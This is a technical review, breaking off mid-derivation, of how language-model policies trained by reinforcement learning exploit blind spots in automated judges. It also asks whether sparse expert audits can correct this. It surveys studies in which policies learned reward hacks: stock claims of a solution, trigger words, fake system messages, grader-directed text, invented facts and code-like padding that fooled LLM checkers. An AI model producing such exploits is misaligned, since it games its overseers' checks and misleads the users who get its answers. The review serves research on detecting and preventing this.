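# Policies that exploit blind spots in automated reward judges, and the limits of sparse expert audits

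## How a policy is trained on an automated judge and checked by experts

Developers of large language models often finish training with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scorer rates each one numerically, and the training algorithm updates the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer is usually automated because training produces far more answers than people could read. But automated scorers make mistakes, and a model trained on their scores tends to produce more of the answers they overrate. One proposed remedy is the sparse expert audit, in which an expert checks a small random share of the answers and the trainer uses the verdicts to correct the automated scores.

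### From a reward to an update

A prompt, x, is the text the model receives, such as a programming problem. A response, y, is the text it writes back. To write a response, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws a token, and repeats until the response ends, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole response, πθ(y | x), where θ stands for the model's parameters. Researchers call this distribution over responses the policy. The reward is the number a response receives.

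Training aims to raise the expected reward, but nobody can sum over every text a model might write, so the trainer has to work from samples. In their survey *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) derive the rule that makes this possible, the policy gradient:

change in θ ∝ E[ A(x, y) · ∇θ log πθ(y | x) ]

E is an average over prompts and the policy's own responses. The gradient term is the direction in which a small change of parameters raises the log-probability of y fastest. The advantage, A, is how far the response's reward is above or below a baseline. The update makes the response more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative, with a stronger effect the further A is from zero.

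Without the logarithm, the update would adjust likely responses more often than unlikely ones for the same reward, because they appear more often in the samples. The gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, and the division exactly cancels this over-representation. Probabilities sum to one, so giving every response the same reward produces an expected update of zero. Subtracting a constant baseline from all rewards therefore changes the noise in the update but not its expected direction.

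In the simplest setting, the judge gives the whole response a single score, and every token receives the same advantage. If a long program earns its reward because of one line, the update raises the probability of all the other lines too.

### Why the reward comes from a judge

The policy changes with every update, so it keeps producing responses that nobody has scored before. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a modest academic run of 600 training steps, with 64 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt, for a total of 307,200 responses. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training on about 144,000 questions with 64 responses to each. A single pass over those questions would produce about 9.2 million responses. An expert who took one minute to review each would need 17 years of nonstop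 work.

A judge is a cheap automated scorer used in place of an expert. It gives every response a score, J. The expert label, G, is the trusted verdict that the trainer would use instead if it were free. Judges come in three main kinds.

A learned reward model is a neural network that maps a prompt and a response to a number. It is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labelled with the better response, until the difference between the two scores predicts the label. Nathan Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. The reward models that Wang and colleagues used as judges in their reinforcement learning runs picked the better response in 79.8% of pairs they had not seen.

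A language model can also grade directly, without any training on preference pairs. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for open-ended tasks such as medical consultation. The grader receives the prompt, the response and one criterion from a rubric, and outputs True or False. Each criterion has a weight, and the response earns the weights of the criteria it meets. A model that can grade from a rubric is attractive because evaluating such tasks typically requires human experts.

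For code, the judge is often a partial test suite. Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) note in *SWE-RM* that these tests are a widely used source of feedback in reinforcement learning for coding agents. Training on automatic checks like these is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The checks are exact about what they cover, but a program can pass every available test and still fail on inputs that the tests leave out, as Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) observe in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*.

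The work needed for a check depends heavily on the task. A reward model reads the response once, while a grading model reads it once per criterion. In *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, replaying an existing test on another program takes a single execution, but a careful audit of one coding run is a multi-step session in which an AI agent builds the software and runs tests repeatedly. The gap between routine and expert checks is usually smaller in research experiments. Wang and colleagues use two reward models with 8 billion parameters each as the expert and models with one to two billion as judges, so the expert is roughly ten times the size of the judge. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, train on programming and arithmetic problems where the strong check could easily be run on everything, but they deliberately limit its use to study rationing.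 None of these experiments uses paid specialists, and the reliability of the expert label is largely assumed.

### Group relative policy optimization

The policy gradient needs a baseline. Proximal policy optimization, long the standard method, gets one by training a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes less compute. It samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline.

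If the judge gives four responses in a group the rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean reward is 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward gives a centered advantage of +0.5 for each response with reward 1 and −0.5 for each with reward 0.

The original form of GRPO also divides the centered advantages by the group's standard deviation. Each of the four deviations is 0.5 in size, so the mean squared deviation is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 gives normalized advantages of +1, +1, −1, −1.

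This calculation uses the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squares by the number of responses, here four. Shen and colleagues define GRPO this way, as do Bay and Yearick (2026) in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Li and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of responses. Dividing the sum of squares, 1, by three and taking the square root gives 0.577, so the advantages shrink to ±0.866. *DeepSeekMath* writes only "std", which could mean either. The choice rescales every advantage in a group by the same factor and never changes a sign, but it matters when comparing numbers across papers.

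A response's advantage also depends on its companions. If only one response in the group had passed, the same reward of 1 would have earned more:

| Rewards in the group | Response | Centered | Normalized, population | Normalized, sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | reward 1 | +0.5 | +1 | +0.866 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | reward 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.866 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | reward 1 | +0.75 | +1.732 | +1.5 |
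| 1, 0, 0, 0 | reward 0 | −0.25 | −0.577 | −0.5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | reward 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When all the rewards in a group are the same, whether the responses all passed or all failed, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no update. Bay and Yearick calculate that this would happen in 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates.

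For rewards of 0 and 1, they also derive the exact size of the update. The average gradient term over the passing responses minus the average over the failing ones gives the direction from failure toward success. GRPO scales this difference by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, when advantages are normalized, and by σ² when they are only centered. For the evenly split group, σ is 0.5, so the factors are 0.5 and 0.25. For the group with a single pass, σ is 0.433 and the factors are 0.433 and 0.188. Normalization therefore gives relatively more weight to prompts on which the policy nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds.

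*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats the division as a source of bias and proposes a variant called Dr. GRPO, which removes it, along with a division by response length, and keeps the centered advantage. Centering does little harm, even though the group mean includes the response being scored. Bay and Yearick show that the centered advantage is a rescaled version of the comparison with the other responses alone. In the even group, a passing response scores 2/3 above the other three responses' average of 1/3, and three quarters of 2/3 is the 0.5 found above. The trainer's choice of step size absorbs the factor of three quarters.

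GRPO also keeps a safety limit from the older method. Once a token's probability has moved a set fraction from its value at sampling (20% in Li and colleagues' runs), the advantage stops pushing it further in the same direction.

### The KL penalty

Training for reward can lead the policy to write text quite unlike the starting model's, so many trainers penalize the policy more the further its distribution over responses moves from the starting model's. They usually measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and a weight β sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given divergence.

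The weight varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04 and Wang and colleagues used 0.005, while many implementations set it to zero, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025).

### Audits

The scores alone are not enough to identify where the judge is wrong. Moya and colleagues prove this for a judge that accepts or rejects responses and never rejects a correct one. Their proof compares two worlds with the same prompts, starting policy and judge. Every accepted response is correct in one world, but some are wrong in the other. Because training uses only the judge's verdicts, both worlds produce statistically identical records of responses, rewards and parameter updates. No test that uses only these records can tell the two worlds apart. Someone who understands the task can read a response and see that it is wrong, but only by using information from outside the record.

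The trainer decides whether to audit each response by drawing a random variable Z, which equals 1 with probability ρ, the audit rate, and 0 otherwise. If Z is 1, the expert examines the response and returns the label G. If Z is 0, the response goes into training with only the judge's score. Because the trainer chooses ρ, every response's chance of an audit is known, and any later reweighting depends on knowing it.

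Designs differ in which responses enter the draw for an expert audit. Wang and colleagues may audit any response, at rates from 2% to 20%. Moya and colleagues audit only responses that the judge accepted, at rates of 25%, 50% and 100%. This saves expert labels, since they assume that any response the judge rejects is wrong. Li and colleagues also audit only accepted responses, and in some of their designs a single draw covers a whole group of responses.

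Low audit rates leave most of training unchecked. At a 2% audit rate, a training step with 512 responses gets about ten audits, and a group of eight responses has an 85% chance of getting none.

If the second response in the earlier group with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0 is actually wrong, the judge's score still gives it a centered advantage of +0.5, so the update makes a wrong response more likely. If an expert labeled all four responses, the rewards would be 1, 0, 0, 0. The second response's advantage would then be −0.25, and that of the first, which is correct, would rise from +0.5 to +0.75. But with an audit rate of 5%, the expert checks the second response in only one out of twenty such groups. In the other nineteen, it is treated as correct unless the trainer gives the rare audits more weight.

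The standard correction adds the gap between the expert's label and the judge's score to the reward, scaled up to account for the responses that nobody checked. This makes the reward right on average over many random draws of responses to audit, but the policy trains on one draw at a time and changes after each. It is therefore an open question whether random audits stop the policy from exploiting the judge.

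## What a judge's blind spot is and how a policy comes to exploit it

All judges make mistakes. Many do little harm in training, but the ones a policy can learn to cause are dangerous. A blind spot is a recognizable class of responses that the judge reliably scores above their expert labels, such as wrong answers that open with a confident claim to be right. An exploit is a response that falls in a blind spot and earns the policy a reward.

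### Blind spots and random noise

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random noise from systematic error. Under random noise, the judge accepts every wrong response with one fixed probability and rejects every correct response with another, regardless of the prompt or wording. A systematic error depends on the prompt or the response itself. Random error rates therefore stay constant throughout training, while the policy can change the rate of a systematic error by changing what it writes.

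A blind spot is a class of responses on which the judge systematically errs in the policy's favor. The test is whether, among responses that experts labeled wrong, the judge accepts those in the class more often than the rest. A purely noisy judge also overrates wrong responses on average, since it accepts some of them, but the policy can't improve their chances by rewording them.

Suppose a judge gives 1 to correct responses and 0 to wrong ones, but reverses 20% of its verdicts at random. Correct responses then earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2, a lead of 0.6. An update sometimes reinforces a wrong response, but similar responses usually earn nothing afterward, and those updates make them less likely. For a reversal rate p, the lead is 1 − 2p, which is positive when p is below one half.

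Now suppose another judge's only mistake is to accept any response containing a certain phrase. If one wrong response in a hundred contains the phrase, this judge accepts 1% of wrong responses, a twentieth of the noisy judge's rate. But a wrong response with the phrase always gets a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer, so the policy can reach the maximum reward by including the phrase every time, without solving anything.

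An update changes the probability of similar responses as well as the rewarded one, so the harm comes from mistakes that recur across similar responses. A judge that always gives the same text the same verdict can still be noisy if its mistakes follow no pattern the policy could learn.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much random noise training can tolerate. They trained the language model Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, and rewarded it for the share of tests passed. In the main experiment, each time a prompt came up, there was a fixed probability that they would reverse every test result for its whole group of 16 responses. They then scored the trained models on 90 other problems using the true results.

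Training without noise raised the score from 0.487 to 0.890. With noise rates up to 20%, the score stayed within one percentage point of 0.890, and at 30% it was 2.0 points lower. The best score in training was 8 points lower at 40% noise and 30 points lower at 50%. The small losses are uncertain; at 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing a whole group turns each reward r into 1 − r, which flips the sign of every advantage in the group. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is 1 − 2p times the clean one. With 20% noise, it keeps its sign and 60% of its size, which explains why training tolerates the noise. Reversing whole groups may also be milder than reversing individual responses. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of individual responses at a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for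 whole groups and 0.900 without noise, but they ran the individual version only twice.

Plesner and colleagues state that this noise does not model persistent blind spots, and their runs with real judges gave different results. In these runs, a language model read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 early in training and ended at 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. That pattern suggests exploitation, but they did only one run per judge and did not establish what the policy was exploiting.

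Egashira and colleagues removed this uncertainty by putting errors of their own design into an otherwise perfect checker. Their task was decimal arithmetic, with problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two small open models for up to 500 steps and tested each on 500 new problems:

| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B, % correct | OLMo3-7B, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
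| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing a certain affirmative word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing a programming language's name | 0.6 | 2.0 |

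Random errors at a rate of 50% lowered performance by between 1.5 and 13.5 points. The blind spots lowered it by 16 points or more, and one of them destroyed the skill. Rejecting a common format did almost no harm, because the models learned to avoid that format. A checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed progress, because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. When a checker wrongly rejects certain answers, training moves the policy away from them, but a blind spot rewards bad answers, so training moves the policy toward them.

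The two trigger words led to such different results because of what the policy wrote along with them. It mostly kept its correct reasoning and added the affirmative word at the start, but with the programming language's name it learned to write a short program followed by an invented output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would receive from a perfect checker. They tested about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, each in a separate training run. Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage made performance collapse, while those with a positive one made it level off too early. Rarer phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear from the responses before they did damage.

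The judge's error rate before training predicts little of this. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues changed the checker that accepted near misses so that it accepted only those on one side of the true value. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, yet the results got worse, especially for OLMo. The models apparently learned from the one-sided errors to overshoot or undershoot.

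### Exploits in real training runs

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a natural blind spot that was discovered when a training run collapsed. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large general-purpose model, which compared each response with a reference answer. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. It had learned to write stock phrases that announce a solution and then stop, and the judge kept accepting these responses.

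Zhao and colleagues then gave ten nearly empty responses of this sort to a range of judges, on five sets of questions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 67% of the time on average, and OpenAI's GPT-4o 15% of the time. Yet on normal responses, the two judges agreed with human graders almost equally well, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.88 for Qwen and 0.90 for GPT-4o. Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal the weakness because they use normal responses, hardly any of which are empty. Zhao and colleagues nearly eliminated this blind spot by retraining a judge on examples of nearly empty responses.

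Adding exact rules to a judge helps only where the rules apply. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for AI agents that use simulated phone apps. Its checker compares an agent's actions with a reference sequence. It requires exact matches for items such as an email's identifier, but uses a language model to judge free text. When the developers used the checker as a reward, the agent learned to exploit it in search tasks, where only the final message to the user counts. The agent filled that message with increasingly complex text resembling code, which overwhelmed the language model and led it to accept false answers. The developers stopped this by adding a general check on the message's style.

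A person would spot either of these exploits immediately. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) describe subtler ones in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with a language model grading each answer against a rubric. Some runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models, not used in training, served as the reference. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong grader agreed with it on 92% of both.

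To follow exploitation over time, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and listed the criteria that the grader credited only at the later one. Their exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, weighted by each criterion's importance, that all three panel members reject. If the grader newly credits 100 equally important criteria and the panel unanimously rejects 39, the rate is 39%. This rate measures what the policy has just learned, whereas the exploit rate, h, is the share of all sampled responses that are exploits.

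With the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. By the end, most of the policy's newly earned credit was for things the panel could not find in the answers. With the strong grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

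The weak grader made seven times as many mistakes as the strong grader, but they were of much the same kinds. Of the two graders' 53,447 wrong credits, 36% went to answers that met only part of a criterion, 35% to answers that only implied the required content or left it out, and 29% to answers that made a related but different point. These proportions barely changed during training, so the policy was producing more of the same kinds of exploits rather than discovering new ones. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise with the weak grader on medical questions. The main weakness of the evidence is that Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once and used AI models as the reference.

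They also found a problem that no grader could fix by applying the rubric better. After a model was trained with the strong grader on medical questions, the panel preferred its answers to the original model's on 86% of prompts when judging with the rubric. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the original model's answers on 78%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and the trained model wrote longer answers with more false claims. An expert who audited with the same rubric would approve many of these answers. Whether a judge has a blind spot therefore depends partly on what the expert is asked to assess.

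### Which blind spot a policy finds first

A judge can have many blind spots, and the policy may never find most of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, set out to predict before training which one a policy would exploit first. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They therefore multiply the two rates:

exposure = N × (share of responses showing the pattern) × (false-positive rate)

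N is the number of responses per training step, 256 in the reported runs. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses with this pattern that the judge accepts. The two rates come from the starting policy and the judge, so exposure is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step when training begins.

Lyu and colleagues studied 14 types of worthless answers to mathematics problems, including meaningless symbols, bare claims of correctness and text posing as instructions to the grader. They found only 19 such answers among 174,760 responses from their unmodified policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, so they trained it to produce them. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 examples of its own correct answers, after replacing some with worthless ones. Each type made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they trained three versions of the policy so that each type appeared once at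 each percentage. Because a given judge's false-positive rates were the same for all three versions, they could change how often the policy produced a type of worthless answer without changing how the judge treated it.

The experiments consisted of 36 GRPO training runs of 300 steps each, using seven judges. Of these runs, 21 used planted patterns with hard problems, 12 used planted patterns with easy problems, and three were controls with nothing planted. A pattern counted as exploited once wrong answers that fit the pattern and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points at two consecutive evaluations.

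The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern to increase sharply was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six runs and was the one the policy produced most often in only two. In five runs it led on neither factor. The judge's general accuracy did not predict exploitation. One judge was a retrained version of another and was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), yet the policy exploited the retrained judge in all three runs on hard problems and the original in only one.

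Exposure's advantage over the false-positive rate looks smaller on a broader measure. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the false-positive rate alone. Much of that accuracy comes from patterns that the judge almost never accepts, which either score rules out. The false-positive rate is a weaker predictor among the patterns that the judge does accept.

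Six further runs, each with only two planted patterns, tested this choice directly. Here are two of them, with the same judge:

| Run | Pattern | Share of responses | False-positive rate | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | exploited from step 60 |
| A | Claim of an unstated proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | not exploited |
| B | Claim of an unstated proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | exploited from step 60 |
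| B | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | not exploited |

In run A, the policy initially produces 256 × 0.0213, or about 5.5, claims of authority per step. The judge accepts 61% of them, which gives 3.33 rewarded exploits per step. The judge accepts a larger share of claims of an unstated proof, but the policy produces so few that only 1.35 per step earn a reward. In run B, the policy produces more fake system messages than claims of proof, but the judge rejects most of the fake messages. Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training, and exposure predicted the right pattern in all six runs.

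Exposure also predicts when exploitation starts. In the main runs, each exploited pattern had received between 234 and 804 rewarded responses before exploitation began. If a pattern needs a roughly fixed number of rewards, doubling the rate of rewards should halve the time to onset. The onset time did scale as about one over exposure. For run A, the curve fitted to the main runs predicted onset at step 82, with a 90% window from 44 to 153. Exploitation began at step 60, inside the window but earlier than predicted, as in the other five two-pattern runs. Rewards arrive faster as training goes on, because each one makes the pattern more common.

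Given these counts, an expert who checked a random 5% of accepted responses would see about 12 to 40 examples of the exploit before it took off. The counts don't show whether so few corrections could outweigh the hundreds of rewards that went unchecked.

Exploitation happened only on hard problems, which the original policy solved in just one or two of eight attempts. No pattern spread on easy problems, even at exposures up to 9.4. GRPO's normalization helps explain this. When the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight responses, each accepted response has an advantage of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)). Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems and about 64% of responses to easy ones. These rates give advantages of about 1.9 and 0.7, so a successful exploit was reinforced more than twice as strongly on hard problems. On easy problems, an exploit also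 competes with many correct answers. A pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time does no better there than the average response, so its positive and negative advantages roughly cancel out. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, which may account for some of the contrast.

The study is small. It used one policy with 1.5 billion parameters and problems with whole-number answers, and the 12 runs with exploitation started from just three versions of that policy. Planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, though only 3% to 3.8% in the two-pattern runs. The detectors recognized only the 14 known families, and a larger policy might find others. Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run had no planted patterns, so planting is not always necessary. Exposure predicts only the first exploit, and in some runs another pattern later took over.

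Newer judges have fewer of these particular flaws. Lyu and colleagues tested two Qwen models released in 2026. One accepted essentially only one of the 14 patterns, but did so on 85% of problems. The other accepted no pattern on more than 1.5% of problems.

### Borderline cases

A flaw that the policy never samples is still a blind spot, because the definition concerns the judge, but it is not yet dangerous. The original policy of Lyu and colleagues gave worthless answers in 19 of 174,760 responses. Even if a judge had accepted all of them, the exposure would have been 0.03, or about eight rewards in 300 steps, far fewer than the 234 that the quickest pattern needed. Their three control runs showed no exploitation. Egashira and colleagues saw the same with a model that never wrote the programming language's name. The checker that had ruined the other models did not harm it. Such a flaw can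 become dangerous if later fine-tuning changes what the policy writes.

A style that the judge overrates only slightly may also go unexploited. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the leading pattern in a follow-up run, the judge accepted another pattern 30% of the time. This was a blind spot, since the judge's accuracy figures imply that it accepted at most 7% of the policy's ordinary wrong answers. But the judge accepted 26% of all responses, including correct ones, so the pattern scored only four percentage points above the group average and never became common. Egashira and colleagues found a similar effect when they made their most destructive error, a false reward for the programming language's name, occur only half the time. The policy stopped exploiting it.

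Slight overrating can matter more when scores are graded and GRPO normalizes them. If four otherwise equal responses score 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, dividing by the standard deviation gives the first an advantage of +1.732, the same as if the scores were 1, 0, 0 and 0. A tiny but consistent preference is therefore reinforced as strongly as a large one when the responses are otherwise equal.

A correct response that contains the exploited pattern is not itself an exploit, because its expert label is as high as its score, so Lyu and colleagues count only wrong answers. Correct responses with the pattern can still hold training back. In Egashira and colleagues' runs with the affirmative word, the policy learned to include the word almost everywhere, so nearly every response earned the full reward. This left no reward differences within the groups, so the advantages were zero and learning stalled.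 An expert who looked at one of the correct responses would find nothing wrong with it.

Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the flawed checker with the perfect one at regular intervals. With the affirmative word, using the perfect checker for one step in ten restored most of the lost performance. The policy kept using the word, but the flawed checker then accepted every answer and its rewards carried no training signal, so the policy learned almost entirely from the steps with correct rewards. With the programming language's name, the same schedule only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required using the perfect checker on every second step.

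## How optimizing a flawed judge lowers true quality

A policy that has begun to exploit its judge often keeps improving for a while, because the judge rewards correct responses too. Overoptimization is the later stage of training, when the judge's score still rises but true quality falls. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with a weak medical grader, and its HealthBench score rose and then fell while the grader's reward kept rising. Blind spots can cause such a drop because the probabilities of all responses sum to one. Once the judge rejects few of the policy's responses, exploits can become more common only if correct responses become rarer.

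### The original curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall with a simulated expert, because collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive. The simulated expert was a reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train judges with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each judge and scored the results with the simulated expert.

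They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the judge picks its favorite, so the policy's parameters never change. The other way was reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty in most runs. In both cases, they measured how far the result had moved from the starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) when n is 1,000. Two formulas fitted the expert's reward, counted from the starting model's level:

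best-of-n: gain = d(α − κd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − κ ln d)

The constants α and κ differ between the methods and between judges. Roughly, α sets how much each step away from the starting model helps, and κ sets how quickly that benefit wears off. Setting the slope to zero shows that best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2κ), and its whole gain is gone at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/κ − 1) and would lose its whole gain at about 2.7 times that distance.

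Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying various shapes, so a good fit alone is weak evidence for them. They tested the best-of-n formula more strongly by fitting it to results for n up to 1,000 and then correctly predicting the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start of optimization, where its slope is infinite.

Random error does not explain the fall. If the judge's score is the expert's reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, then raising the score by one unit raises the expected true reward by

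variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

When true quality and the judge's error have equal variance, half of every gain in score is real. The real fraction is always positive, so this kind of noise inflates scores but never makes true quality fall as scores rise, though noise that is occasionally enormous behaves differently. Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the judge's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, a judge may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. The policy reaches this blind spot only after moving some distance from its starting point.

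Larger judges had a smaller κ, while α hardly changed in reinforcement learning, so the peak came later and was higher. More training data also helped, but judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as much new data improved results substantially, while going over the same data four times did not help.

### What later work confirmed and revised

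The curve for reinforcement learning also describes methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality and found that this curve had half the error of a quadratic one.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and a policy tries to pick a good response using M comparisons. Two limits apply. A policy within K nats of the starting model can gain at most σ√(2K), even with perfect knowledge. And M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the policy can't do better than picking the best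 of those. Together:

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Moving further than about ln(pM) nats adds risk without raising the possible gain, so a tenfold increase in data justifies only about 2.3 more nats. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter expert and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the peak reward did grow roughly as the square root of ln M. But ln M fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. Aouad and colleagues selected among sampled responses and did not train any policies.

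Wang and colleagues also found that training the judge on more data helps. They measured the unbacked share, which is the part of the judge's gain that the expert's scores do not match. When the judge picked the best of 64 responses, this share was 42% for judges trained on 5,000 pairs, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000. Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes also helps. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) retrained the judge in each of four rounds. Overoptimization shrank but did not disappear, and most methods gained little after the third round.

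Optimizing a flawed judge doesn't always make true quality fall. In the reinforcement learning runs of Wang and colleagues, between 41% and 66% of the judge's final gain was not backed by the expert's reward, yet the expert's reward leveled off instead of dropping, which they credit to the KL penalty. In an exploratory run with a penalty five times weaker, the expert's reward ended slightly below its peak, by 0.067 standard deviations. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty works much like stopping early. It limits how far the policy moves from its starting point but doesn't improve the reward at a given distance.

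An average that stays flat can still hide serious damage, however. Wang and colleagues asked their trained policies about studies, laws and companies that do not exist. Policies trained with one judge invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before training. Another judge rewarded looking diligent, and policies trained with it learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving one. They left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21% before training. Neither judge could check facts, and each policy learned to produce whatever its judge overrated.

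A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is also a poor guide to how well it trains a policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared language models as judges of creative writing. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate than those that answered at once, but in seven of eight comparisons, the policies trained with the quick judges reached a higher peak score. One reasoning judge produced a better policy after 250 steps of its own training, when its accuracy was 79.2%, than after 300 steps, when it was 82.3%. However, the two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, and the rankings depend on a learned expert. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, the policies trained with quick judges won 42, which is too close to half to show which kind of judge trains better policies.

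The evidence on how policy size affects exploitation is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, but *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that they tested only those two sizes. Mahmoud and colleagues saw about the same growth in exploitation at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. With a reasoning judge, Raychev and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, a 4-billion one around step 320, and two smaller ones near the end of the 460 steps. This need not contradict Gao and colleagues, since a larger policy might reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that visible exploits in one coding environment appeared only above a certain policy size. In *SpecBench* (2026), however, more capable coding models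 had a smaller gap between their scores on visible and held-out tests, and the gap never closed.

### When exploits crowd out correct responses

Fitted curves describe the fall in true quality but don't explain when it begins. Moya and colleagues derive the conditions under which it begins for a judge that either accepts or rejects each response. Let c, h and r be the probabilities that the policy's next response is correct, an exploit or rejected. The judge gives every accepted response a reward of 1, so the average reward is the acceptance rate, a = c + h. The exploit share of accepted responses is s = h/a.

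They model training as a smooth movement of the parameters along g, the gradient of a. This movement can only raise a, but a is the same however it divides between c and h. To follow the division, they track the ratio h/c, which rises exactly when s does. Let C, H and R be the gradients of ln c, ln h and ln r. Each is the direction in which a small parameter change makes that group grow fastest in proportion to its size. Then:

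rate of change of ln(h/c) = (H − C) · g

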